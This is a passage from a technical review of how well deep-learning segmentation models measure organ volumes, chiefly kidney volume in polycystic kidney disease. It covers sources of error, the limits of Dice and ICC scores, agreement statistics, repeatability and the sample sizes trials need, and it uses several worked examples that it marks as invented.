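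The best remedy is to scan with thinner slices. When the scans already exist, the group should compare only scans of similar slice thickness and tell readers to include a voxel when it appears to be at least half kidney.

### Resampling, hole-filling and the cut-off

Most models change the voxel size before they segment the image. For example, Koukoutegos and colleagues resampled their CT scans to voxels of 1.75 mm. The software then converts the mask back, and each conversion can smooth the surface. Smoothing the mask of a rounded object and then applying a cut-off of 0.5 moves its edge inwards. A blur about 3.5 mm wide would reduce the volume of a sphere with a radius of 5 mm by about a quarter, but that of a sphere with a radius of 50 mm by only 0.3%.

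*Segmentation-based quantitative measurements in renal CT imaging using deep learning* reports that, on ordinary CT scans, TotalSegmentator's average error in kidney volume was 7% with its 3 mm model and 3% with its 1.5 mm model. However, the 3 mm model ran on scans with contrast dye and the 1.5 mm model on scans without it, so resolution may not explain the whole difference.

The group can measure this error without running a model by converting an expert mask to the model's voxel size and back, then calculating how much the volume changes. The final volume should always come from a mask on the scan's original voxels.

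Hole-filling raises the volume or leaves it unchanged. It helps when the model has left gaps inside cysts, but it can also add the fat at the centre of the kidney, which the protocol excludes. That fat connects to the outside where the vessels enter, so it is not a closed hole in 3D. But on slices above and below that point, kidney tissue can surround the fat completely, and software that fills holes slice by slice will then add it.

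The effect of the cut-off depends on how sharply the model's predicted probability changes at the edge. Suppose the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 over 1 mm. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 would then move the edge outwards by 0.2 mm, which adds about 1% to the volume of a sphere with a radius of 50 mm and about 13% to one with a radius of 5 mm. Researchers should therefore fix the cut-off and every clean-up step in advance.

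### A new scanner, contrast phase or MRI sequence

CT brightness follows a standard scale, so water has about the same value on every machine, but MRI has no such scale. *MRSegmentator* (2024), which presents a model for both kinds of scan, notes that patient movement and uneven magnetic fields also distort MRI images, and that the contrast between tissues varies with the protocol. A border that is obvious in one MRI sequence may therefore be faint in another.

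On CT, the outer layer of the kidney is much brighter than the inner part soon after contrast dye is injected, but a minute or two later they look alike. A model trained on later scans might leave out some of the inner part on an early scan, which would lower the measured volume.

Segmentation accuracy can vary widely between hospitals. In *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation*, the best fine-tuned model's mean Dice score ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 across four hospitals. Median slice thickness ranged from 1 to 3 mm, and the scanners came from several manufacturers. The patients also differed, so scanning differences may explain only part of the variation in Dice score.

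Colliander and colleagues pooled published results on polycystic kidneys and found only a slight difference between MRI sequences. This is reassuring, but the comparison is mostly between different studies, so it doesn't show how much one model's volumes would change if a hospital switched sequences halfway through a project.

A patient's two scans should come from the same scanner and sequence where possible. If a hospital replaces its scanner, it can scan a few volunteers on the old and new machines within days of each other. Their kidneys will hardly have changed, so a consistent difference between the measured volumes comes from the equipment or the model.

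### Random errors and errors that follow the patient

Some errors vary from scan to scan independently of the patient, and these partly cancel in a group average. If each volume in the invented study had a random error with a standard deviation of 8%, the standard deviation of the error in a 300-patient average would be about 0.5% (8% divided by the square root of 300). A bias of 3% would remain 3% no matter how many patients the group included. Averaging also doesn't reduce the error in a single patient's volume, which matters when that volume is close to the limit between two Mayo classes.

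Large errors cancel out less than small ones. A mask can be at most 100% too small, but it can be several times too large, so a few bad masks may raise the average volume. In the pancreatic tumour study, which allowed one prompt and no corrections, the Dice score was below 0.50 on 22.6% of scans with nnInteractive and 33.8% with MedSAM2. Some of the disagreement reflects the blurred borders of these tumours. The mean Dice score between two radiologists who outlined the same 30 scans was 0.74.

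Two models can also share a bias. *Comparison of multi-organ CT image segmentation tools for whole-body [18F]FDG-PET/CT clinical imaging* compares TotalSegmentator with another task-specific tool, MOOSE. Their lung volumes were close to each other, but both differed significantly from the manual volumes. Their kidney volumes had the least bias. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and a model that measures one organ well may not measure another well.

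Other errors change with the severity of the disease, and even a constant edge shift can cause this. If the edge is always 1 mm too far out, a 200 mL kidney gains about 8.5% and a 1,500 mL kidney about 4.3%, treating both as spheres. Patients with early disease would therefore have the larger percentage error. The larger kidney has 7.5 times the volume of the smaller one, but the measured ratio would be only about 7.2.

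Koukoutegos and colleagues found that the difference between their model's volumes and the manual ones widened substantially for the largest kidneys. Over a median of 3.6 years, the average total kidney volume in their 30 patients rose by 609 mL when measured by hand and by 534 mL, or 12% less, when measured by the model. One possible cause is that the network worked on blocks 168 mm long, while the average kidney was 185 mm long on the first scan and 199 mm on the second.

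### When accuracy differs between groups of patients

In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) ran 18 published brain tumour models on MRI scans of 648 patients with glioma, a group of tumours that includes glioblastoma. They scored the segmentations for the 576 patients whose reference masks contained more than swelling around the tumour. After allowing for six clinical and demographic factors, differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the remaining variation in accuracy, depending on the measure, while differences between models accounted for 4% to 22%.

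Tumour type mattered most. Dice scores for tumours other than glioblastoma were lower than those for glioblastoma, by 1.37 standard deviations for the part that does not take up contrast dye and 1.05 for the part that does. Scores were also 0.33 to 0.77 standard deviations lower in patients who had only a biopsy than in those whose surgeons removed the whole visible tumour. The scans came before surgery, so the operation cannot have caused the errors. Ruffle and colleagues suggest that a tumour with an unclear border is hard for software to outline and for surgeons to remove.

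Age had small and inconsistent effects, and the models segmented the whole tumour slightly better in men. Only 55 patients had a tumour other than glioblastoma, so the estimates for that group are imprecise. Some models had trained on scans from some of the patients, and the researchers could not fully account for this. Dice scores do not show whether the poorly measured tumours came out too large or too small.

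Breast cancer gives a clearer example of a difference by age. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained nnU-Net on breast MRI scans from 349 patients in each of three age groups. The mean Dice score against expert masks was 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under, 0.733 for the middle group and 0.770 for those aged 55 or over. Yet the youngest group's tumours were on average 66% larger than the oldest group's. Larger tumours should score higher for the same edge error, so the model probably placed the edges less accurately in younger patients or missed more of their tumours.

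Parikh and colleagues then tested possible causes of the gap between age groups. Giving every group the same number of easy and hard cases in training barely changed the gap, from 0.040 to 0.036. Training on masks made by another model widened it to 0.066. The nnU-Net planned for polycystic kidneys would be trained on nnInteractive's masks, so it could learn any group difference in uncorrected masks and enlarge it. This is a good reason for a specialist to correct every training mask.

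Scoring the original model against machine-made masks instead of expert ones also made the gap look 40% larger than it was. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to features that make younger patients' tumours harder to learn.

The evidence on age is mixed. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), a related audit of the same dataset, reports that the disadvantage for younger patients remained after allowing for the source of the scans. But in *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), a competition in breast tumour segmentation, the entrants' accuracy was largely similar across age, breast density and menopausal status. The disadvantage may depend on the model, the training method or the test patients. *Divergence-aware training with automatic subgroup mitigation for breast tumor segmentation* proposes a possible remedy, which is to give more weight in training to groups the model segments poorly.

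*Fairboard* and the breast cancer study by Parikh and colleagues tested only task-specific models, not promptable ones. A user's prompts might reduce such gaps by showing where the tumour is, but a blurred border is hard for the user to locate too. If the size or direction of the error differs between groups, a study can find a false difference or miss a real one. The kidney group should therefore record each patient's age, sex, Mayo class and scanner to compare the errors across them.

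## Testing the volumes against expert measurements

To measure these errors, researchers compare the model's results with an expert's hand-drawn outlines of some of the same scans. Many papers report only the Dice score and treat a high one as a sign that the volume is right. A high score rules out the largest volume errors, but it still allows errors that would change a patient's treatment.

### How much volume error a Dice score allows

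Suppose the reference mask has R voxels, the model's mask has M, and the two share I voxels, so the Dice score is D = 2I / (R + M). The shared part cannot be larger than the smaller mask. If the model's mask is the smaller one, I is at most M, so

D ≤ 2M / (R + M)

Solving for the ratio of the volumes gives M / R ≥ D / (2 − D). If the model's mask is the larger one, I is at most R, and the same steps give M / R ≤ (2 − D) / D. The volume ratio can therefore lie anywhere in this range:

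D / (2 − D) ≤ M / R ≤ (2 − D) / D

For a score of 0.90, the range is 0.818 to 1.222. Three masks with that score, compared with a reference mask of 1,000 voxels, could look like this:

| Model's mask | Its size in voxels | Voxels shared with the reference | Dice score | Volume error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, partly in the wrong place | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Entirely inside the reference | 818 | 818 | 0.90 | −18% |
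| The whole reference plus a margin | 1,222 | 1,000 | 0.90 | +22% |

For the hypothetical patient with a kidney volume of 1,062 mL, these masks would give 1,062, 869 and 1,298 mL. The smallest value puts the patient in Mayo class 1B and the other two in 1C.

For a given Dice score, the volume error is largest when one mask lies entirely inside the other, as happens when a model places the edge too far in or too far out all the way round. Averaging over patients cannot remove these consistent errors. To guarantee a volume within 5% of the reference, the Dice score would have to be at least 0.976.

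A correct volume can also come from a bad mask. If a model misses 50 mL of kidney and marks 50 mL of liver as kidney, the total is right, but the two errors may not cancel in the next patient. Researchers therefore need to check the overlap between the model's mask and the expert's as well as the volume.

Measurements that combine several masks can be less accurate than the quality of the masks suggests. *CardioSynergyNet* (Alqahtani, 2026) describes a task-specific network for heart MRI that had a mean Dice score of 0.905 on full-heart scans from 20 test patients. That average counts the background as one of four structures, so the score for the heart itself was probably lower. The network's measurements of area and mass correlated above 0.92 with the reference values, but the correlation for ejection fraction was only 0.66.

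Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat. A chamber that holds 150 mL when full and 75 mL after contracting has an ejection fraction of 50%. If the model's full volume is 5% too small and its contracted volume is 5% too large, the result is 44.7%, although both masks could have Dice scores above 0.97. If both volumes were 5% too large, the result would still be 50%.

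### Small organs, thick slices and averaged scores

The same edge error lowers the Dice score of a small organ more than that of a large one. Women's organs are smaller on average, so a model can score lower in women even when it places the edges equally well. Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, measured this effect without using a model. They took expert masks of organs, muscles, bones and vessels from the MRI scans of 25 men and 25 women, enlarged and shrank each mask by 1 mm, and averaged the two Dice scores, then did the same with 3 mm.

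| Size of structure | Women's average score lower by, 1 mm error | Women's average score lower by, 3 mm error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 mL | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 100 to 1,000 mL | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Over 1,000 mL (lungs and liver) | about 0 | about 0 |

The 1 mm errors gave average scores close to those another group published for a real model on the same cohort, such as 0.94 compared with 0.95 for the kidneys. Real errors are less uniform because models also miss parts of organs or mark the wrong tissue. Still, the experiment shows that a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between men and women is weak evidence that a model works less well for one sex. Häntze and colleagues suggest also comparing distances between the surfaces of the masks, which do not depend on organ size in this way.

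In a study of volumes, however, the effect of size is real because the same edge error makes a smaller kidney's volume less accurate.

Slice thickness can distort some overlap scores too. *When voxels are not equal* (2026) evaluates an nnU-Net on 283 CT scans of patients with kidney tumours, with slices 0.5 to 5 mm apart. One score compares the two masks in a small neighbourhood around each voxel on the edge. A neighbourhood defined as a number of voxels covers more tissue on thick slices, which raised the score by 0.031 on those scans. With a neighbourhood defined in millimetres, the difference was −0.012. A hospital that used the voxel-based score and switched to thinner slices could therefore see its model's score fall even if the masks were no worse.

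The paper also reports that three reasonable ways of averaging Dice scores differed by up to 0.25 for some structures, and that the ranking of the three methods varied by structure. Such gaps can arise when tumours differ in size. If a model scores 0.95 on a 100 mL tumour and 0.45 on a 1 mL tumour, the average per tumour is 0.70, but pooling the voxels of both tumours gives a score just under 0.95. A Dice score is hard to compare with others if the paper does not explain how it was averaged.

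### Volume bias, limits of agreement and slope

Comparing the volumes themselves avoids these problems. In this invented test, a specialist and a model measured total kidney volume on the same eight scans:

| Patient | Specialist (mL) | Model (mL) | Difference (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 420 | +20 |
| 2 | 600 | 610 | +10 |
| 3 | 800 | 830 | +30 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 990 | −10 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,190 | −10 |
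| 6 | 1,500 | 1,470 | −30 |
| 7 | 1,900 | 1,840 | −60 |
| 8 | 2,600 | 2,490 | −110 |

The volume bias is the average difference, −20 mL, or −1.6% of the specialist's average of 1,250 mL. The limits of agreement, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised in 1986, show how far a single patient's volume may be off:

limits = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

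The standard deviation is 46 mL, so the limits are −111 and +71 mL. If the differences follow a normal distribution and do not depend on kidney size, about 95% of new patients should have differences between these limits.

But the differences do depend on size. The model's volumes are too high for small kidneys and too low for large ones. Fitting a straight line to the model's volumes gives

model volume = 57 mL + 0.938 × specialist's volume

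With perfect agreement, the line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. This line gives 526 mL for a 500 mL kidney, which is 5% too high, and 2,403 mL for a 2,500 mL kidney, which is 4% too low. The bias is only −1.6% because these errors partly cancel. A study comparing kidney volumes in early and late disease would underestimate the difference.

Most of the width of the limits came from the slope of the line, since only about 12 mL of scatter remains after accounting for kidney size. The group could use the equation to correct the volumes, but it would have to test the correction on other patients, because a line fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data.

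The specialist's volumes also contain errors, and random error in the reference lowers the slope. With a range of kidney sizes as wide as in the table, a reference error with a standard deviation of 40 mL lowers the slope by only 0.3%. If the patients' true volumes had a standard deviation of 100 mL, the same error would lower the slope by 14%, even with a perfect model. The test scans should therefore cover the full range of sizes. Deming regression, which fits a line while allowing for error in both measurements, is another safeguard.

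Limits of agreement are misleading when a few scans go badly wrong. Suppose 19 of 20 volumes have errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2%, and the last is 60% too high. The limits become −24% and +30%, which is far too wide for the 19 good scans and still doesn't include the bad one. A plot of every difference against kidney size makes such a scan obvious, and the report should list the largest errors separately.

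### Why a high ICC can hide large errors

Many papers summarise agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = σ²(patients) / (σ²(patients) + σ²(error))

Here σ² is a variance, the square of a standard deviation. An ICC of 1 means that there is no measurement error. The result depends on how much the patients differ as well as on how accurate the measurements are. In the invented example below, the model and the specialist each make random errors with a standard deviation of 50 mL in every group:

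| Standard deviation of true kidney volume | ICC | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 700 mL | 0.995 | ±139 mL |
| 250 mL | 0.96 | ±139 mL |
| 100 mL | 0.80 | ±139 mL |

The errors are identical in all three groups, and only the mix of patients changes the ICC. Even at an ICC of 0.995, which many readers would call almost perfect, the limits for a 1,000 mL kidney are about 14% either way, equal to nearly three years of average growth. The same model would have a lower ICC in a trial that enrolled only patients with similar volumes.

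There are also several kinds of ICC. An ICC for absolute agreement falls if the model's volumes are all 100 mL too high, whereas an ICC for consistency is unaffected. The ordinary correlation coefficient is even less strict, and would be 1 for a model that always reported exactly half the specialist's volume.

### Cartilage, muscle and discs in San Francisco

Hoyer, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested promptable models as measuring tools on more structures than almost any other group, in *Clinical utility of foundation models in musculoskeletal MRI for biomarker fidelity*. The team, at the University of California, San Francisco, collected 913 MRI scans with expert masks in 12 datasets. More than half the scans were of the knee, about a third were of the lower spine, and the rest were of the thigh, hip or shoulder. The researchers gave SAM, SAM 2 and MedSAM one box per structure on each slice,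 and switched off SAM 2's memory so that it treated every slice separately. They used 70% of the patients in each dataset for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing.

Without fine-tuning, the scores ranged from good to unusable. This table shows the mean Dice scores of SAM 2, which was usually the best of the three at this stage:

| Target | Scans in the dataset | SAM 2, zero-shot | SAM 2, fine-tuned |
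|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh bone on hip scans | 42 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Vertebrae and discs, side view | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Thigh muscles, fat, bone and nerve | 50 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Knee bones and cartilage | 300 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Shoulder blade | 28 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Knee cartilage and menisci | 86 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Knee cartilage on scans made to study its composition | 39 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Across all datasets and models, fine-tuning raised the Dice score by a median of 0.14, and 83% of the fine-tuned scores were at least 0.90. MedSAM improved the most. On the shoulder blade, for example, its score rose from 0.32 to 0.92. The gains were largest for thin or low-contrast targets such as cartilage, as in the studies of arteries and retinal vessels.

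Hoyer and colleagues then calculated the same measurements from the expert masks and from the fine-tuned models' masks. For cartilage thickness, the limits of agreement were ±0.18 mm. The ICCs below come from the test patients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measurement | Test patients | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of the upper thigh bone | 7 | above 0.999 |
| Volume of the quadriceps muscle | 9 | 0.999 (0.996–1.000) |
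| Cartilage thickness, outer side of the shin bone | 14 | 0.996 (0.987–0.999) |
| Cartilage thickness, shin bone, on scans with lower contrast | 45 | 0.89 (0.85–0.94) |
| Height of the disc between the top two lumbar vertebrae | 13 | 0.97 (0.90–0.99) |
| Height of the disc just above the lumbar spine | 9 | 0.81 (0.36–0.95) |
| T2 of kneecap cartilage | 7 | 0.51 (0.00–0.69) |

Most of these figures are high, but the test groups were small. T2 measures how quickly the MRI signal fades, which reflects the composition of the cartilage. For T2 in the kneecap, the standard formula gave an ICC of 0.83 and a method suited to irregular data gave 0.51, from the same seven people. Bones and muscles vary greatly in size between people, so their high ICCs partly reflect the mix of patients.

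The paper describes its standard ICC as a measure of absolute agreement, but the values in its supplementary table, including the 0.996 for cartilage thickness, match the formula for consistency. That 0.996 would be the same if all the model's thicknesses were 0.3 mm too low, so only the comparison of averages can reveal a constant offset. Hoyer and colleagues report a bias below 0.6 mm for the height of the disc between the top two lumbar vertebrae. A lumbar disc is about 10 mm high, so a bias near that limit would be about 6% of its height.

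Whether ±0.18 mm is good enough depends on the use. It implies a standard deviation of about 0.09 mm, so averaging over 200 knees reduces the random error to less than 0.01 mm. For one patient, 0.18 mm equals several years of typical cartilage loss. Hoyer and colleagues call the limits comparable to the published precision of repeated knee scans, but that precision also includes the effects of repositioning and rescanning the patient, which in practice would add to the segmentation error.

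The boxes are a larger problem for interpreting the results, because Hoyer and colleagues computed them from the expert masks. Disc height benefited most, because they measured it as one side of the smallest rectangle around the disc, and the box prompt was already a rectangle fitted around the expert's outline. An ICC of 0.97 for disc height is therefore weak evidence that the model can find the top and bottom of a disc without help.

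To remove the need for expert masks, the researchers trained a detector to draw the boxes. This lowered the mean Dice score by 0.05 to 0.11 across five datasets, with the smallest loss on the shoulder and the largest on the thigh. A Dice score of 0.93 allows volume errors from −13% to +15%, while a score of 0.85 would allow errors from −26% to +35%. The agreement with expert measurements comes from the version with expert boxes, but the paper's clinical applications used the detector.

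In one of these applications, the software measured cartilage and menisci in 1,109 knees over four years, and a statistical model used the results to predict which knees would need replacement in the next four years. Its AUC was 0.76, meaning it had a 76% chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen knee that was replaced than to one that was not. Guessing would give 0.5, and age, sex and body mass index alone gave 0.60. The measurements evidently contained useful information, but this is little evidence that the thicknesses in millimetres were right. The researchers expressed each thickness relative to knees with little or no arthritis that the same software had measured, so the predictions would be the same if the software made every cartilage 0.3 mm too thin.

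The other application was a screening tool for 930 knee scans. At a setting that correctly passed 90% of normal knees, its first stage caught 42% of the abnormal ones. The researchers intend it only to set the order in which radiologists read scans, and every scan would still get a full reading.

Hoyer and colleagues did not have repeat readings for every dataset, so they made no new comparison between experts. Without one, it is unclear how much of the ±0.18 mm comes from the expert. Apart from one multicentre knee collection, all the scans came from a single health system, and the test patients came from the same datasets as the training patients. The study did not include a conventional network such as nnU-Net, which might have measured the same structures just as well without boxes.

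A comparison with an expert also cannot reveal an error that both measurements share. Hoyer and colleagues calculated muscle and bone volumes from the slice thickness, not the distance between slices. If the thigh scans had gaps between slices, the expert's volumes and the model's would both be too low by the same percentage, and their agreement would still look excellent.

### Prostate and heart measurements on ultrasound

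Ultrasound images are noisier than MRI and depend more on the person holding the probe. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (Qin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adapts SAM 2 to ultrasound. The resulting model, SonoBase, has a new image encoder and was trained on a collection of about 457,000 ultrasound images. The researchers checked several clinical measurements as well as segmentation overlap.

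Qin and colleagues measured prostate volume on 3D scans of eight patients. The average error was 6.3 mL (16%) with a point prompt and 3.6 mL (9%) with a box. Both prompts came from the reference masks. The researchers note that the box result is within the 11.4% by which observers differed in another study. With eight patients, that comparison is only suggestive, and the averages appear to ignore the direction of the errors, so they don't show whether the volumes were mostly too high or too low.

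MedSAM2 did far worse on the same scans. With a box prompt, the 95% confidence interval for its average error was 35 to 48 mL, compared with 2 to 5 mL for SonoBase. The figures for SonoBase imply an average prostate of about 39 mL, so MedSAM2's error was about as large as the organ. Its masks barely overlapped the reference (average IoU 0.02), so it probably missed the prostate altogether, even though it works well on CT and MRI.

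SonoBase also gives a real example of a good overlap score hiding a bias. On ultrasound sweeps of 270 fetal abdomens, its masks overlapped the reference better than those of SAM 2 or MedSAM2 when all three were given a box prompt. But its outlines were about 3.5% inside the expert's boundary. With the circumference averaged over each sweep, SonoBase's error was 18.9 mm and MedSAM2's was 14.8 mm. After a linear correction to each model's measurements, all three had an error of about 14 mm.

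The heart measurements had a similar bias. Over 100 patients, SonoBase prompted with a box overestimated ejection fraction by an average of 5.5 percentage points (limits of agreement −6.7 to +17.7). Doctors consider an implanted defibrillator when the ejection fraction is 35% or lower, so the bias could make an eligible patient appear ineligible. SonoBase put 13 of the 100 patients on the wrong side of that threshold, compared with 18 for MedSAM2, 42 for SAM 2 and 11 for an nnU-Net trained on the same collection of heart scans.

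Qin and colleagues fitted a correction on half of the patients and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 2,000 random splits. The average error fell from 6.6 to 5.0 points. The equation in the invented kidney example would need this kind of test before anyone used it.

The researchers also ran the expert masks through their own measurement software. Ejection fractions calculated from those masks correlated with the recorded values at only 0.94, so even perfect masks would not have reproduced the recorded values exactly. For fetal head circumference, the expert masks gave an average error of 1.4 mm, compared with 1.8 mm for SonoBase. Most of the model's apparent error may therefore have come from converting masks into measurements.

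### A test for the kidney study

The hospital group could test its own measurements on 100 of the 300 enrolment scans, chosen to include enough patients from every Mayo class. Two specialists would each outline the kidneys without seeing the model's masks or each other's outlines. Correcting the model's masks would be quicker, but specialists tend to leave the existing edges where they are, which would make the agreement look better than it should. Tracing the 200 kidneys would take each specialist 50 to 150 hours.

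The people who will prompt the model in the real study should also prompt these scans, following the same protocol. Reference prompts would give the model better information than it will have in the study, as the detector boxes in San Francisco showed.

Differences in millilitres usually grow with the size of the kidney, so the group should analyse percentage differences. If these have a standard deviation of 5%, the limits of agreement are the bias ± 9.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for each limit extends about 1.7 points either way with 100 scans, and about 3.7 with 20. A test on eight patients, like the one for prostate volume, leaves the limits very uncertain.

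The second specialist's measurements provide a baseline for judging the model's agreement with the first. Suppose the model and both specialists make independent random errors, each with a standard deviation of 3%. The differences between the model and one specialist would then have limits of agreement of ±8.3%, and so would the differences between the two specialists. These limits would look poor without the second comparison, which would show that the model is as precise as a specialist. How narrow the limits need to be still depends on the decision the volume will inform.

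The group should report the bias, the limits and the slope with their confidence intervals, along with a plot showing every scan. It should also give the bias separately for men and women, for each Mayo class and for each scanner. The ICC can go in the same table if the range of kidney volumes is given next to it. These results would describe the accuracy of a single measurement. The group would need repeat scans to find out how much of a measured change is real.

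## Measuring change over time

The hospital group scans each patient twice to measure how fast the kidneys grow. Comparing the model with experts on single scans only partly shows how well it measures that growth. In the hypothetical 46-year-old patient, 5% growth in a year increases kidney volume by 53 mL, from 1,062 to 1,115 mL. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3%, or about 32 mL, the error in the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 46 mL, nearly as large as the year's growth.

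Errors that stay the same from visit to visit distort measured growth much less. A model that always measures 10% too low would give 956 and 1,004 mL for this patient, which is still growth of 5%. A method can therefore agree badly with experts on volume and still measure growth well, or the reverse. In the study by Koukoutegos and colleagues, the ICC between the model's volumes and the manual ones was 0.97 on the first scan and 0.96 on the second, yet the model's volumes showed 12% less growth than the manual ones.

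### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely measurements agree when the same patient has another scan before any real change can occur, with the same scanner, sequence, reader and software. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when one or more of those conditions change.

A task-specific model normally gives the same mask for the same image, so its repeatability depends on how the patient lies, how deeply they breathe in, and noise in the image. With a promptable model, repeatability also depends on the reader, who places new prompts and corrects the mask differently at each visit. A change of reader or model version between visits affects reproducibility. The instability that Germani and colleagues measured by moving a box slightly is mostly a repeatability problem, whereas disagreement between users about what to outline is a reproducibility problem.

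If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add. In an invented example, scanning contributes a standard deviation of 2.5%, new prompts by the same reader 0.5%, and that reader's corrections 1.5%. The total is √(2.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 3.0%. Without variation from prompts, the total would fall only to 2.9%. If different readers measured the two scans, and the standard deviation between readers were 3.6%, the total would rise to 4.7%.

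### The repeatability coefficient

To measure repeatability, researchers scan a group of patients twice within a few days or weeks. For n patients, with dᵢ the difference between patient i's two measurements, the within-patient standard deviation is

s_w = √(Σ dᵢ² / 2n)

The 2 is there because each difference contains the errors of two measurements. Kidney errors tend to grow with the size of the kidney, so it makes sense to use percentage differences. Here are five invented patients:

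| Patient | First scan (mL) | Second scan (mL) | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 841 | +5% | 25 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 980 | −2% | 4 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,249 | +4% | 16 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 1,413 | −6% | 36 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,061 | +3% | 9 |

The squares add up to 90, so s_w = √(90 / 10) = 3%. The repeatability coefficient is the difference that two measurements of an unchanged patient should exceed only 5% of the time:

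RC = 1.96 × √2 × s_w ≈ 2.77 × s_w

If the measurement error is 3%, the repeatability coefficient is 8.3%. *Improving Kidney Volume Measurement Reproducibility in ADPKD by Averaging Measurements* (Dev, Zhu and colleagues) reports that kidneys grow by about 5% a year on average in polycystic kidney disease, and *Clinical Quality Control of MRI Total Kidney Volume Measurements* (Zhu, Dev and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 2.8% to 5.5% for patients with or without tolvaptan. These rates are below the coefficient, so two scans a year apart usually cannot confirm that one patient's kidneys have grown. If the true growth over the year is 5%, the measured change will usually fall between −3% and +13%, and it will exceed 8.3% in only about one patient in five. At that growth rate, the scans must be about 2.3 years apart to have an 80% chance of showing a change above 8.3%.

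A repeatability coefficient applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. A value from one reader on one scanner is too small for a patient whose second scan comes from another hospital, because it doesn't include the variation between scanners.

### What the error costs a trial

A trial compares group averages, so it can detect changes much smaller than the repeatability coefficient, but measurement error increases the number of patients it needs. Suppose true yearly growth varies between patients with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a variance of 16. Measuring growth takes two scans, and an error of 3% on each adds 2 × 3² = 18, for a total variance of 34. The number of patients needed is proportional to this variance, so the trial needs 34 / 16 ≈ 2.1 times as many as it would without measurement error.

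For example, if a drug cut average growth from 5% to 3.5% a year, a trial with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would need about 112 patients per group with error-free measurements and about 238 with the 3% error. If the trial ran for two years and each patient's growth rate stayed steady, the true differences would double while the measurement error stayed the same, and 143 patients per group would be enough.

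According to the review *Abdominal Imaging in ADPKD*, detecting a difference in kidney growth between two treatment groups takes four times as many patients when volume is estimated with simplified methods, such as the ellipsoid formula, as when it is measured by manual outlining. The review describes the simplified methods as equivalent to manual outlining for assigning patients to severity classes, where small errors matter less.

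### What repeat scans show for kidneys

Dev and colleagues scanned 17 patients with polycystic kidney disease twice within three weeks. A kidney growing 5% a year would gain about 0.3% in volume in that time. Five observers outlined the kidneys by hand on one MRI sequence and corrected a task-specific model's masks on five sequences. *Test Retest Reproducibility of Organ Volume Measurements in ADPKD* (2024) describes a similar test of a newer 3D model on 19 patients. Both papers give the average absolute difference in volume between the two scans. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, multiplying that average by 0.89 gives the within-patient standard deviation. The last column uses the trial described above.

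| Method | Average difference between scans | Within-patient standard deviation | Repeatability coefficient | Patients needed, compared with error-free measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, one sequence | 5.9% | 5.2% | 14% | 4.4 times |
| Corrected model masks, one sequence (mean of five) | 4.5% | 4.0% | 11% | 3.0 times |
| Corrected model masks, five sequences averaged | 2.5% | 2.2% | 6% | 1.6 times |
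| The same, leaving out the most extreme of the five | 2.1% | 1.9% | 5% | 1.4 times |
| Newer 3D model, five sequences averaged | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3% | 1.2 times |

With a coefficient of 3%, growth of 5% would be detectable after one year in nearly nine out of ten patients. Averaging across the five sequences works because their errors are partly independent, and it requires no extra scanning when the hospital already acquires all five. Observers in Dev and colleagues' study took an average of 21 minutes to correct all five masks, compared with 13 minutes to outline one sequence by hand.

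These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the two studies share authors and perhaps patients. The 1.3% also depends on a step that corrected outlying measurements. *Quantitative assessment of renal structural and functional changes in chronic kidney disease* reports 3.8% within-patient variation in kidney volume on repeat MRI, so the 3% in the invented study is plausible for one sequence.

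Zhu and colleagues studied the sources of variation in volume measurements from 109 routine MRI exams of polycystic kidneys. When three readers corrected the same model-generated masks, their volumes typically differed by 0.8%, while volumes from the five sequences within an exam varied by 4.6%. Differences between sequences contributed much more variation than the corrections did, although readers who place their own prompts will differ more than readers who start from the same mask.

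Part of the variation between sequences was consistent. Volumes were 1.2% to 1.8% above the reference on T2 sequences and 1.5% below it on the T1 sequence, so a patient with a T1 scan one year and a T2 scan the next would appear to gain about 3% in volume. Acquisition errors caused some of the rest. In 45% of the exams, at least one sequence had a fault such as breathing during the scan, which can make the scanner image part of a kidney twice or miss it. In one exam, two duplicated slices raised the volume from 3,592 to 3,741 mL. Even a perfect mask would have included the duplicated tissue, because it was in the image.

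Automatic measurements of other organs can be similarly repeatable. *Magnetic resonance imaging based deep-learning model* reports that measured total testicular volume varied by about 2% over five repeat scans, close to the variation in manual measurements.

There seem to be no published repeat-scan results for organ or tumour volumes measured with a promptable model. The closest result is in *OsiriXGPT* (Candito, Mun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a SAM-based segmentation tool built into a radiology viewer. The paper reports a repeatability coefficient, but it compares manual and model-assisted outlines of the same scan, so it excludes variation from rescanning the patient. The kidney group would therefore have to measure the repeatability of nnInteractive itself.

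### The hippocampus on different scanners

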